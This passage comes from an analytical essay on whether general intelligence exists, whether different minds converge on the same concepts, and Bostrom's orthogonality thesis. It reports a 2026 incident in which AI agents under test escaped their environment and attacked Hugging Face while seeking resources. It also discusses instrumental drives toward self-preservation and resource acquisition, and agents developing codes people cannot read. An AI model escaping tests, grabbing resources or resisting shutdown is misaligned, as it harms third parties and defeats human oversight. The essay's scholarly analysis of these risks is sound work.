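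Two prominent AI researchers had the same disagreement in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that our feeling of being general is an illusion. His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory to search through them as a computer does.

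LeCun supports his view by counting functions. A visual system might receive a million signals, each on or off, and have to detect whether a certain pattern is present. With only three signals, there would be 2^3 = 8 possible pictures and 2^8 = 256 functions that assign yes or no to each picture. With a million signals, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, a number with about 300,000 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.

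A brain can represent only a minuscule share of these functions. Suppose a full description of its wiring takes a quadrillion bits. Then it has at most 2^1,000,000,000,000,000 possible arrangements, and each can represent only one function. That exponent has 16 digits, while the number of functions is 2 raised to an exponent with about 300,000 digits.

The count is correct, but it gives every function equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Nearly all of these functions follow no rule, so describing one means listing its answer for every picture, and no computer could store that list either. The count is good evidence that no mind is universal, but it doesn't show that humans are narrower than other minds, or that they lack many functions worth having.

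Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that a finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and the large models behind current AI systems as approximately general in this sense. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

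Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has the same gap as Deutsch's argument, because a brain that could run any program might still lack the right one. The range of things people have invented is better evidence of generality, since evolution can't have selected anyone for designing airliners. But it is slightly biased in our favour, because people invent games that people can play.

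LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their language suggests. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also denied that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* complains that LeCun rejects the idea of AGI but expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Most people would call that AGI, so on this reading LeCun mainly objects to the word.

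### Replacing AGI as a goal

LeCun and three colleagues think the word "general" matters because it affects what engineers try to build. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), proposes a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could adapt to surpass humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills and tasks.

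Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition of the goal for AI must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the usual definitions of AGI or intelligence each fail at least one of these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, but Goldfeder and colleagues consider it inconsistent to call that standard general when human abilities are specialised. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which they think nobody could assess without an ever-growing list of tasks.

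The criticism of Legg and Hutter seems unfair if their definition is used to compare agents, because a scale can be useful even when nothing reaches its top. Legg and Hutter also give more weight to simpler environments, so the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. This argument isn't decisive, because tasks don't all need separate practice. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with shared structure can help each other, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere.

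Their best example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure because its designers built and trained it for that one task. They conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. However, they allow an exception for a system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. This exception is large, because someone who gave both jobs to such a system might not know or care that different parts had done them.

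Adaptability doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem either. The watcher in the lamp example failed because the evidence gave her nothing to learn from, so a faster learner would have done no better. SAI avoids the problem by covering only human tasks and other useful ones. But Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "utility" undefined, and mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions.

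A non-human mind could choose other tasks and get a different ranking, as it could with Chollet's 2019 measure. If octopuses chose the tasks, they might treat controlling eight flexible arms as essential and leave out folding laundry.

### Judges who share the trait

The choice of tasks may be biased even when the judges are trying to be fair. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that humans judge the success of a species by things like technology, complex culture and control of the environment, which are what general intelligence is good at producing. People then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success, which is circular. He suggests that a cheetah that could think about evolution might decide that speed was the most valuable trait.

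Klotz proposes judging species by how long they last, because this doesn't assume intelligence is valuable. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The survivors of mass extinctions tended to be small animals with broad diets, and he finds no sign that intelligence helped. Humans have also developed several ways to wipe themselves out, which he thinks no other species has done.

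His evidence from animals with large brains is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild, but larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. A trait can therefore help individuals survive while making their species more likely to go extinct.

Comparisons of how long lineages have survived depend on what we count as a lineage. Klotz compares a whole group of horseshoe crabs with a single human species, but our ancestors were also alive 450 million years ago. If we count unbroken lines of descent, as Kelly does, every living species is tied. Klotz acknowledges that persistence isn't the only reasonable measure, and that we notice long-lived lineages because the others are gone. Still, his argument about circularity doesn't depend on the horseshoe crabs, and it gives us reason to doubt that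 every capable mind would value general intelligence as highly as we do.

Klotz questions the value of general intelligence but doesn't deny that it exists. He describes humans using it to settle in deserts, tundra, tropical forests and ocean islands. That is evidence of an unusually wide range, whether or not it helps us survive another million years.

### Degrees of generality

A mind can be more or less general without being able to do everything. To compare how general two minds are, we need to say which tasks count and how much time, memory and help each mind gets. We also need evidence from across the whole range of those tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad ability.

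Which of two minds is more general can depend on how much time they have. Suppose one can learn 80 out of 100 tasks in a day and 85 in a year, while the other can learn 40 in a day and 95 in a year. The first is more general given a day, but the second is more general given a year. Hassabis's definition sets no limit on time or memory, while Goldfeder and colleagues insist on realistic limits, so they can disagree about whether humans are general even if they agree about what humans can do.

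How general a mind is depends just as much on the range of tasks considered. People are very general compared with squirrels if the tasks include flying aeroplanes, proving theorems and living in the Arctic. But people can compute almost none of the functions in LeCun's count, and the same is true of every other possible mind.

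## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Every mind can use only a tiny share of the logically possible distinctions, as LeCun's count of functions shows. Different minds might use much the same ones, or two equally capable minds might divide up the world in completely different ways. Experiments can help with this dispute, unlike most of those so far. Researchers can compare the internal states of two AI systems, or ask people and a system to judge the same objects, without first interpreting everything a stranger says, as Davidson's interpreter must.

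A concept here is a distinction that a mind uses to sort things, make predictions or choose what to do. A mind can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, but English speakers can still tell a pale blue shirt from a navy one.

The general argument for convergence goes like this:

1. Minds that live in the same world have to predict many of the same things.
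2. Every mind has limited time, memory and energy.
3. So each does best with distinctions that predict a lot and cost little to use.
4. The world largely determines which distinctions those are.
5. So minds that develop separately will tend to find the same ones.

Step 4 is the doubtful one. A woman and her dog walk down the same street, but the dog mainly wants to know who has been there, and it finds out by smell. The argument works best for distinctions that would be useful to almost any creature, whatever its senses and needs.

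### Minsky's argument about aliens

The AI pioneer Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people could probably converse with extraterrestrials who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thought it would need the idea of a thing to manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal to manage time.

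He supports this by calculating that 50 features in a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways. A mind that treated every combination as something new would hardly ever meet the same situation twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. Grouping features into objects lets a mind recognise the same cup on a different table.

His other argument is that some ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest Turing machines. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the rest made a string of symbols one longer, again and again, which is a basic form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will come across counting long before it finds a close alternative.

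Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, we have only renamed the numbers. If we insist that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting sheep, because a shepherd who put four sheep in a field with five others would record three.

The Turing machine search favors counting because a Turing machine works on a strip of symbols, and repeatedly adding a symbol is one of the easiest things for it to do. A search through other simple processes, such as ones that rotate shapes, might find something else first. Counting is still a good candidate for a universal concept because it is useful to any mind that deals with separate things. Minsky only suspects that the same is true of objects, causes and goals.

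Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and says they may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. Much more advanced aliens might care about things we couldn't understand, though he hopes we could still talk to them about the time and space they use.

### Evidence from distant animals

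Octopuses are a useful test because they are so distantly related to us. Richter and colleagues gave them a problem much like moving a sofa through a narrow doorway, and the octopuses apparently learned something general about getting awkward shapes through holes. In that respect, evolution produced a similar ability twice.

The similarity may not go very deep. Researchers haven't found a body map in the octopus brain like the one in mammals, so an octopus may handle the box without a representation that people rely on. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it has a concept of a corner or a hole, or only a flexible skill in its arms.

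*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) mentions a neural network that maps molecules so that those that smell alike are close together. The map also predicts receptor, nerve-cell and behavioural responses to odours in distantly related species. This suggests that very different animals organise smells in a similar way. But they may have inherited that organisation from a common ancestor, in which case it isn't an example of convergence.

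### Measuring whether two systems agree

AI systems are easier to compare than animals because researchers can read all of their internal states. When a model processes a picture or a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Inputs that the model treats as similar usually have points close together.

Two models may use lists of different lengths, and the third number in one list doesn't correspond to the third number in the other. So researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how each model arranges the points. They can even compare a vision model with a language model by showing one a picture and giving the other its caption.

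One common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares which inputs are close to each other in two models. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a photo of a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one model, and a wolf, a cat and a sheep in the other. The models share two neighbours out of three, so they score 2/3 for that photo. The overall score is the average over all inputs.

Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement. It uses a table for each model of how similar every input is to every other, and scores how well the two tables match. The two measures can disagree. For example, the London Underground map is quite accurate about which stations are next to each other but inaccurate about distances, so when compared with a street map, it would score better on neighbours than on CKA.

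### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues claimed that the representations in AI models are converging. They reported that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between inputs in more and more similar ways. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues regard a picture and a text as two views of the same world, and they conjecture that a system trained on either will learn to represent that world in a similar way.

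*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies the idea to systems that learn to predict how an environment will change. It suggests that having to predict the same environment pushes capable systems towards the same internal structure, which is close to the general argument for convergence. The experiments gave this some support but also showed that a model's architecture limits the convergence.

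Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers had measured it. Larger models tend to produce longer lists of numbers, and this raises their CKA scores even if they have nothing in common. Suppose two models produce unrelated lists of lengths *a* and *b* for *n* inputs. CKA depends on a quantity that we might expect to be about zero in this case, but under standard assumptions its average is actually:

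*a* × *b* ÷ (*n* − 1)

The accidental match therefore grows with the length of the lists. Nearest-neighbour scores are much less affected. With *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, unrelated models score *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) on average, however long their lists are. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

Large models also have more layers, the successive stages in which they process an input. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the best score among that many will be fairly high by luck alone.

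Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions, so that any real relationship disappears, and then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they know what score luck can produce. They set a threshold that luck would exceed no more than 5% of the time, and calculate:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (maximum score − threshold)

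A score below the threshold is corrected to 0. Suppose two small models score 0.40 and their threshold is 0.30. Their corrected score is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.14. If two large models score 0.60 and their threshold is 0.55, their corrected score is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.11. The large models have a much higher raw score than the small ones but a lower corrected score, because chance accounts for more of their raw score.

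Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison that Huh and colleagues had made, with 1,024 pictures and captions and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They checked how closely each measure of similarity rose with the ability of the language model:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
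| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models increasingly matched in which inputs they represented as neighbours, though they didn't match in how far apart they placed those neighbours. Among video models, only the larger ones showed a similar trend. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since any two models that matched completely would also share the same neighbours.

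A correlation of 0.85 means that agreement between models rises fairly steadily with ability. It doesn't measure the share of neighbours that models have in common, which could remain low even as it rises. A correlation of 0.45 remained after the correction, so the correction weakened the evidence for wider convergence without ruling it out.

The dispute has continued. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a low similarity score for the whole arrangement might mean that models organise things differently, or only that the distances between items differ. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement between models, but that the evidence for it, overlapping neighbours, shows one of the weakest kinds.

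### Whether the agreement comes from the world

Models may agree on concepts because the world has a certain structure, or because people have already organised the material they learn from. Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a shared source, as when two witnesses to a robbery have both read about it in the same newspaper. Language models learn from human writing, and vision models learn mostly from pictures that people chose to take, in some cases with captions.

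The measured similarity between models also depends on the test material. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation is a product of both the model and the data it is processing, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all the similarity. Two models might agree very well about photographs of animals and much less about X-rays. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may reflect accidental correlations, and that researchers should look more at how models use their representations in tasks. The shuffling method accounts for agreement that comes from pure chance, but not for agreement that comes from a misleading pattern in the data, such as cows nearly always standing on grass, which both models might have learned.

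AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, offers a cleaner test because it learned chess by playing against itself, never saw a human game, and was not rewarded for playing or thinking like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its internal states. The rules of chess seem to have led both people and AlphaZero to some of the same concepts.

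This is some of the best evidence for the general argument, but chess is a narrow domain with rules that people invented. The researchers also started with human concepts and looked for them in the program. That method can identify concepts the program shares with people, but not any others it might have.

### Comparing people with language models

Psychologists study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. With a dog, a wolf and a sofa, nearly everyone chooses the sofa. With a dog, a wolf and a hamster, some people choose the wolf because the others are pets. The third object affects which features people use to compare the dog and the wolf.

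A large collection of such data, called THINGS, contains 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the judgements came from 12,340 people. They cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three objects. Researchers therefore look for a few underlying dimensions that can predict the choices, and score each object on each dimension.

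*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues compared people on this task with ChatGPT-3.5, which handled only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images. The researchers worked out 66 dimensions for each group. Most of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, including categories such as "animal-related" and visual features such as "fine-grained pattern". People and models arranged the objects in very similar ways, and the arrangement also matched activity in some of the brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

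The match isn't complete. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of a different model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict people's choices. People agree with each other on these questions only about 68% of the time, so we shouldn't expect any method to do much better. The model's predictions fell short of this level, and the differences were clearest for dimensions that depend on vision, which is roughly what we would expect from a model trained on text alone.

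*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) has since extended the task to 77 models, collecting 35,000 judgements from each to find out which features make a model more humanlike.

All these comparisons use objects that people have named and chosen. They can show that a model groups hammers with saws, as people do, but they would miss any useful category a model had that included none of the 1,854 objects.

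### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Researchers need a method that doesn't start from human concepts if they are to find unfamiliar ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed one for chess to find knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one agent can pass on to another.

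AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared a line of play it chose with lines it had explored and rejected. They searched its internal states for a simple pattern that was stronger throughout the chosen line than in the others. Such a pattern might correspond to whatever led AlphaZero to choose that line.

Many patterns found this way could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

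- A concept had to be teachable. They showed examples of it to another AI agent that didn't have the concept, and kept it only if the agent then improved faster at similar positions.
- A concept had to be new. They compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters, and kept the concept only if it contained information that was specific to AlphaZero's games.

In one position, Black's king is weak and White's strongest pieces are already nearby. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black a chance to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that such labels oversimplify.

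Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and went on to new puzzles that used the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reported in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that the players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. The average rose from 24% to about 47%.

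All four improved, but four people are too few to show how large the effect is. One gained only six percentage points, and some of the improvement might have come from practice or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and small.

The result is evidence both for and against convergence. AlphaZero found useful ideas that human chess players had missed for centuries, so people and machines hadn't arrived at quite the same concepts. But the ideas were often new ways of combining and applying familiar ones, and strong players could learn to use them. Deutsch would expect this, since he thinks people can understand anything another mind can explain.

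The study couldn't have found much evidence against Deutsch, however, because the researchers threw out any concept they couldn't teach to another program. If AlphaZero also has concepts that are very hard to pass on, this method would have tended to discard them.

### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues use the name "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Being new isn't enough to make something a xeno-representation. Nobody has met a mermaid, for example, but anyone who knows about women and fish can understand what one would be.

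Researchers can locate a representation in a model without knowing what it means. They have to find the same internal pattern repeatedly, measure when it is active, and show that changing it has a consistent effect on what the model does. They can say what the representation means only if they can express the distinction it makes in human terms.

With familiar concepts, researchers can often do both. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the internal states of language models that is connected with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. People can easily say what this representation relates to because they already have the concept of refusal.

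Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern in a model that becomes active for certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and social situations. Strengthening it changes the model's choice of words and its plans, and suppressing it removes those effects. Researchers could know all this and still have no good account of what the proofs, music and social situations have in common.

A pattern in a model can exist without doing anything, so researchers need to test what happens when the pattern changes. Menon and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found patterns that matched understandable features of the input but had little influence on the model's computation. Similarly, there is a point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as there is between any two points. To count as a concept, that point would have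 to affect what the model does in some stable way.

Even if researchers located such a pattern and failed to interpret it, they might just need more time. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero were missing from human chess until somebody taught them to grandmasters. We can't tell from a failed attempt at interpretation whether people could never have a concept or just don't have it yet.

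### What the counting argument establishes

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a model has far more possible internal distinctions than people can describe. Each distinction corresponds to a group of the model's internal states, just as each function in LeCun's count corresponds to the group of pictures for which it outputs yes. A model with *N* states therefore has 2^*N* possible distinctions.

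If we treat a model's internal numbers as continuous, the model has infinitely many possible states. Georg Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members, so the groups of these states can't all be put in a single numbered list. All the finite descriptions in any language can be, so some groups have no finite description. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so an actual model has a finite number of states. Every group can then be described in principle, if only by listing its members, but the list may be far too long for anyone to use.

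The mathematics is right, but it applies to almost anything. The temperature of a cup of tea can also vary continuously, so there are more possible sets of temperatures than descriptions, but this doesn't mean the tea has thoughts we can't express. The argument applies to human brains too, yet people seem to manage with a fairly modest number of concepts.

Using the argument to show that models have indescribable concepts raises a further problem. If a real model uses a distinction, its program works out which side each state falls on, and that finite program is itself a description of the distinction. No real model could therefore use the groups that have no finite description. Some distinctions may still have only very long descriptions, or descriptions that people cannot understand.

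Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting the possible groups doesn't settle the matter, because most are arbitrary and shouldn't be considered representations. They say only experiments can show which ones a model uses. Their examples of xeno-representations are all hypothetical. One is an internal pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to contain the same letter, but that pattern wouldn't be hard to explain to people.

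Their point about existing research is more persuasive. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truthfulness or sentiment, and then look for it inside a model. This method will find many familiar concepts but can miss unfamiliar ones, so the lack of confirmed xeno-representations is only weak evidence against them. We have some reason to expect them to be in the minority in language models, though, because those models learn mostly from human text, and human categories are among the most useful patterns in it.

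### Concepts that only machines share

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could separately learn the same distinction even if no human has a concept for it. Convergence between machines is therefore not enough to show that they think like us, though people sometimes treat it as evidence that they do.

Machines with unusual senses might quite easily arrive at the same concept as each other, even if people lacked it. An electronic nose identifies odours from the combined responses of many gas sensors. Two such devices, trained separately, might both learn to distinguish between mixtures that smell identical to people. The general argument for convergence would explain their agreement, since they had similar sensors and encountered the same chemicals. Chemists could probably work out what the devices were detecting, and then people would have the concept too. Agreement between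 two machines would be more troubling if nobody could work out what they were detecting.

Training machines to cooperate could also lead them to share concepts that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues describe several experiments in which AI agents had to communicate to complete a task. Kottur and colleagues found that agents could develop codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that began with human language drifted away from ordinary usage when they were rewarded only for success at the task. Ohmer and colleagues found that communicating made the agents' internal representations more alike.

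Agents trained like this might score very highly on mutual nearest neighbours when researchers compared them with each other. To find out whether the agents also shared human concepts, researchers would have to compare them with people, using a wider range of material than the objects people have named.

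## Whether greater intelligence determines what a mind wants

Even if all capable minds came to share their concepts, they might not share their final goals, just as a burglar and a locksmith can know the same things about locks and still want different things. The best-known defence of this idea is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

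Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the machine were very intelligent, it would be very good at counting the sand and getting the equipment it needed, but it need not wonder whether the job was worth doing.

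The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each one is. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, even for engineers who knew how to make it intelligent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, also stresses the word "could" in his supposition that such a machine could have stable, overwhelming final goals.

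Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal by hand, since a short program can define the digits of pi and nobody knows how to define human welfare as precisely. It is less clearly true of language models, whose developers start by training them to imitate people. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Bostrom were wrong about this.

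### Separating wants from beliefs

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose two people believe that a shop is giving away cake. One goes because she wants cake, and the other stays at home because he hates it. Telling him more about where the shop is won't make him go. If Hume was right, a mind could learn any number of facts and still have no reason to act on them until it wanted something.

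Bostrom's thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also become very intelligent without forming those beliefs.

The usual mathematical model of a rational agent makes the same separation. The agent works out a score for each action and chooses the highest:

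score of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

The probabilities express what the agent believes, and the values express what it wants. Suppose a robot calculates that a plant has a 90% chance of living if watered and a 20% chance if not. If the robot gives a living plant a value of 1 and a dead one 0, watering scores 0.9 and not watering scores 0.2, so it waters the plant. If we swap the values, watering scores 0.1 and not watering scores 0.8, so it doesn't water the plant. The robot's predictions and arithmetic are equally good in both cases.

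*Arguing Orthogonality published form*, a forum post introducing a paper on a narrower version of the thesis, uses AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, in the same way. AIXI could in theory pursue almost any goal extremely well. The paper also argues that if people can build human-level machines at all, they can build them with a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

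That second part is harder to establish, because not every mind keeps what it wants separate from what it knows. A man who takes up birdwatching only to spend time with a friend may come to love birds for their own sake as he learns about them. Trained neural networks may also mix knowledge and values, since engineers don't write the values in separately. But to refute Bostrom's thesis, someone would have to show that learning pushes every possible mind towards the same goals.

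### Subgoals that most agents would share

Intelligent agents with different final goals may still behave alike in some ways, because many of them will probably pursue things that are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves unless something counteracted these tendencies.

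Suppose one machine wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and another wants to protect a coral reef. Neither can do much for its goal if someone switches it off, so both have a reason to stay on. Both would benefit from more electricity and computers. Greater intelligence would also help both, because the first could find faster ways to calculate and the second could better predict what harms coral. They therefore share several aims, although neither cares about the other's final goal.

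However, an agent doesn't always have good reason to become more intelligent. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers may also have little use for its own expertise. Some defects in reasoning may not be worth fixing either. If an agent has inconsistent beliefs, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss, but this matters little if the agent never bets. Bostrom expects an agent to be most interested in improving itself if it has an almost unlimited goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

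An agent with an apparently modest goal may still keep using resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do.

Something like instrumental convergence may have occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. By mistake, some tasks had no legitimate solution, and hundreds of the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2026 that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, and had often reasoned that this would be generally useful for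 the group. Omohundro predicted this kind of subgoal. But these agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents whose final goals differ.

### Whether a clever mind would see what is worth wanting

Moral realists believe that there are facts about what is good or right that don't depend on what anyone happens to want. Some of them could argue against Bostrom like this:

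1. There are truths about what is worth wanting.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, as it would discover truths in mathematics.
3. Anyone who fully understands these truths is moved to act on them.
4. So sufficiently intelligent minds would come to want what is worth wanting.

*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of possible combinations of intelligence and goals. A mind whose only goal is to count grains of sand might then be possible at low intelligence but not at high intelligence.

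The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example of a goal that seems mistaken in itself. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except for pain on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Many people feel that he is making a mistake, even though he may be excellent at planning and know all the relevant facts.

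Bostrom replies that the man might be irrational without being unintelligent, since by intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and the like. An agent could have any amount of that skill and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral truths. This reply saves the thesis, but partly by defining "intelligence" narrowly. A realist could object that a mind able to work out physics and economics but never ethics would be very strange. It would be, but Bostrom only has to claim that such a mind is possible.

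Step 3 is the weakest part of the realist's argument. A con artist may understand very well that her victims will suffer and that she is doing wrong, and use that understanding to cheat them more effectively. The realist can reply that she doesn't fully understand. But if the only test of full understanding is whether a person acts on it, step 3 is true by definition, and it becomes less clear that intelligence alone would bring full understanding. Someone with a weak moral motive could also act on a stronger desire instead.

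If the argument succeeded, advanced minds would want what is worth wanting. They still might not want what humans want, because people might be wrong about what is worth wanting.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) raise a different objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity has two main premises. The first is that machines could become superintelligent and escape human control, and the second is that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a disastrous one. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

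The first premise is about general intelligence of the human kind, extended far beyond the human level. General intelligence lets people ask whether their own goals make sense, so a machine that had it could ask whether making paperclips was worthwhile and might give it up. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. If a machine had only that skill, there would be less reason to think that it could outwit people in everything.

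The objection has some force against Bostrom's own writings. In 1998 he included general wisdom in his definition of superintelligence, and a wise person presumably has some idea of which goals are worth pursuing. But in 2012 he defended the orthogonality thesis using a definition of intelligence that does not require wisdom.

There are two replies to Müller and Cannon. First, a machine might be dangerous without questioning its goals, because enough skill at prediction and planning could let it deceive people and take control of equipment. Second, being able to question a goal doesn't determine whether a machine will keep it. A machine that wanted only paperclips could ask whether to go on making them, notice that stopping would lead to fewer paperclips, and carry on. To reach a different answer, it would have to judge the goal by some other standard, and Müller and Cannon would need to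 show that every general intelligence has such a standard. Whether an agent would alter its own final goals also depends on how it measures success.

### Land on intelligence as the only lasting goal

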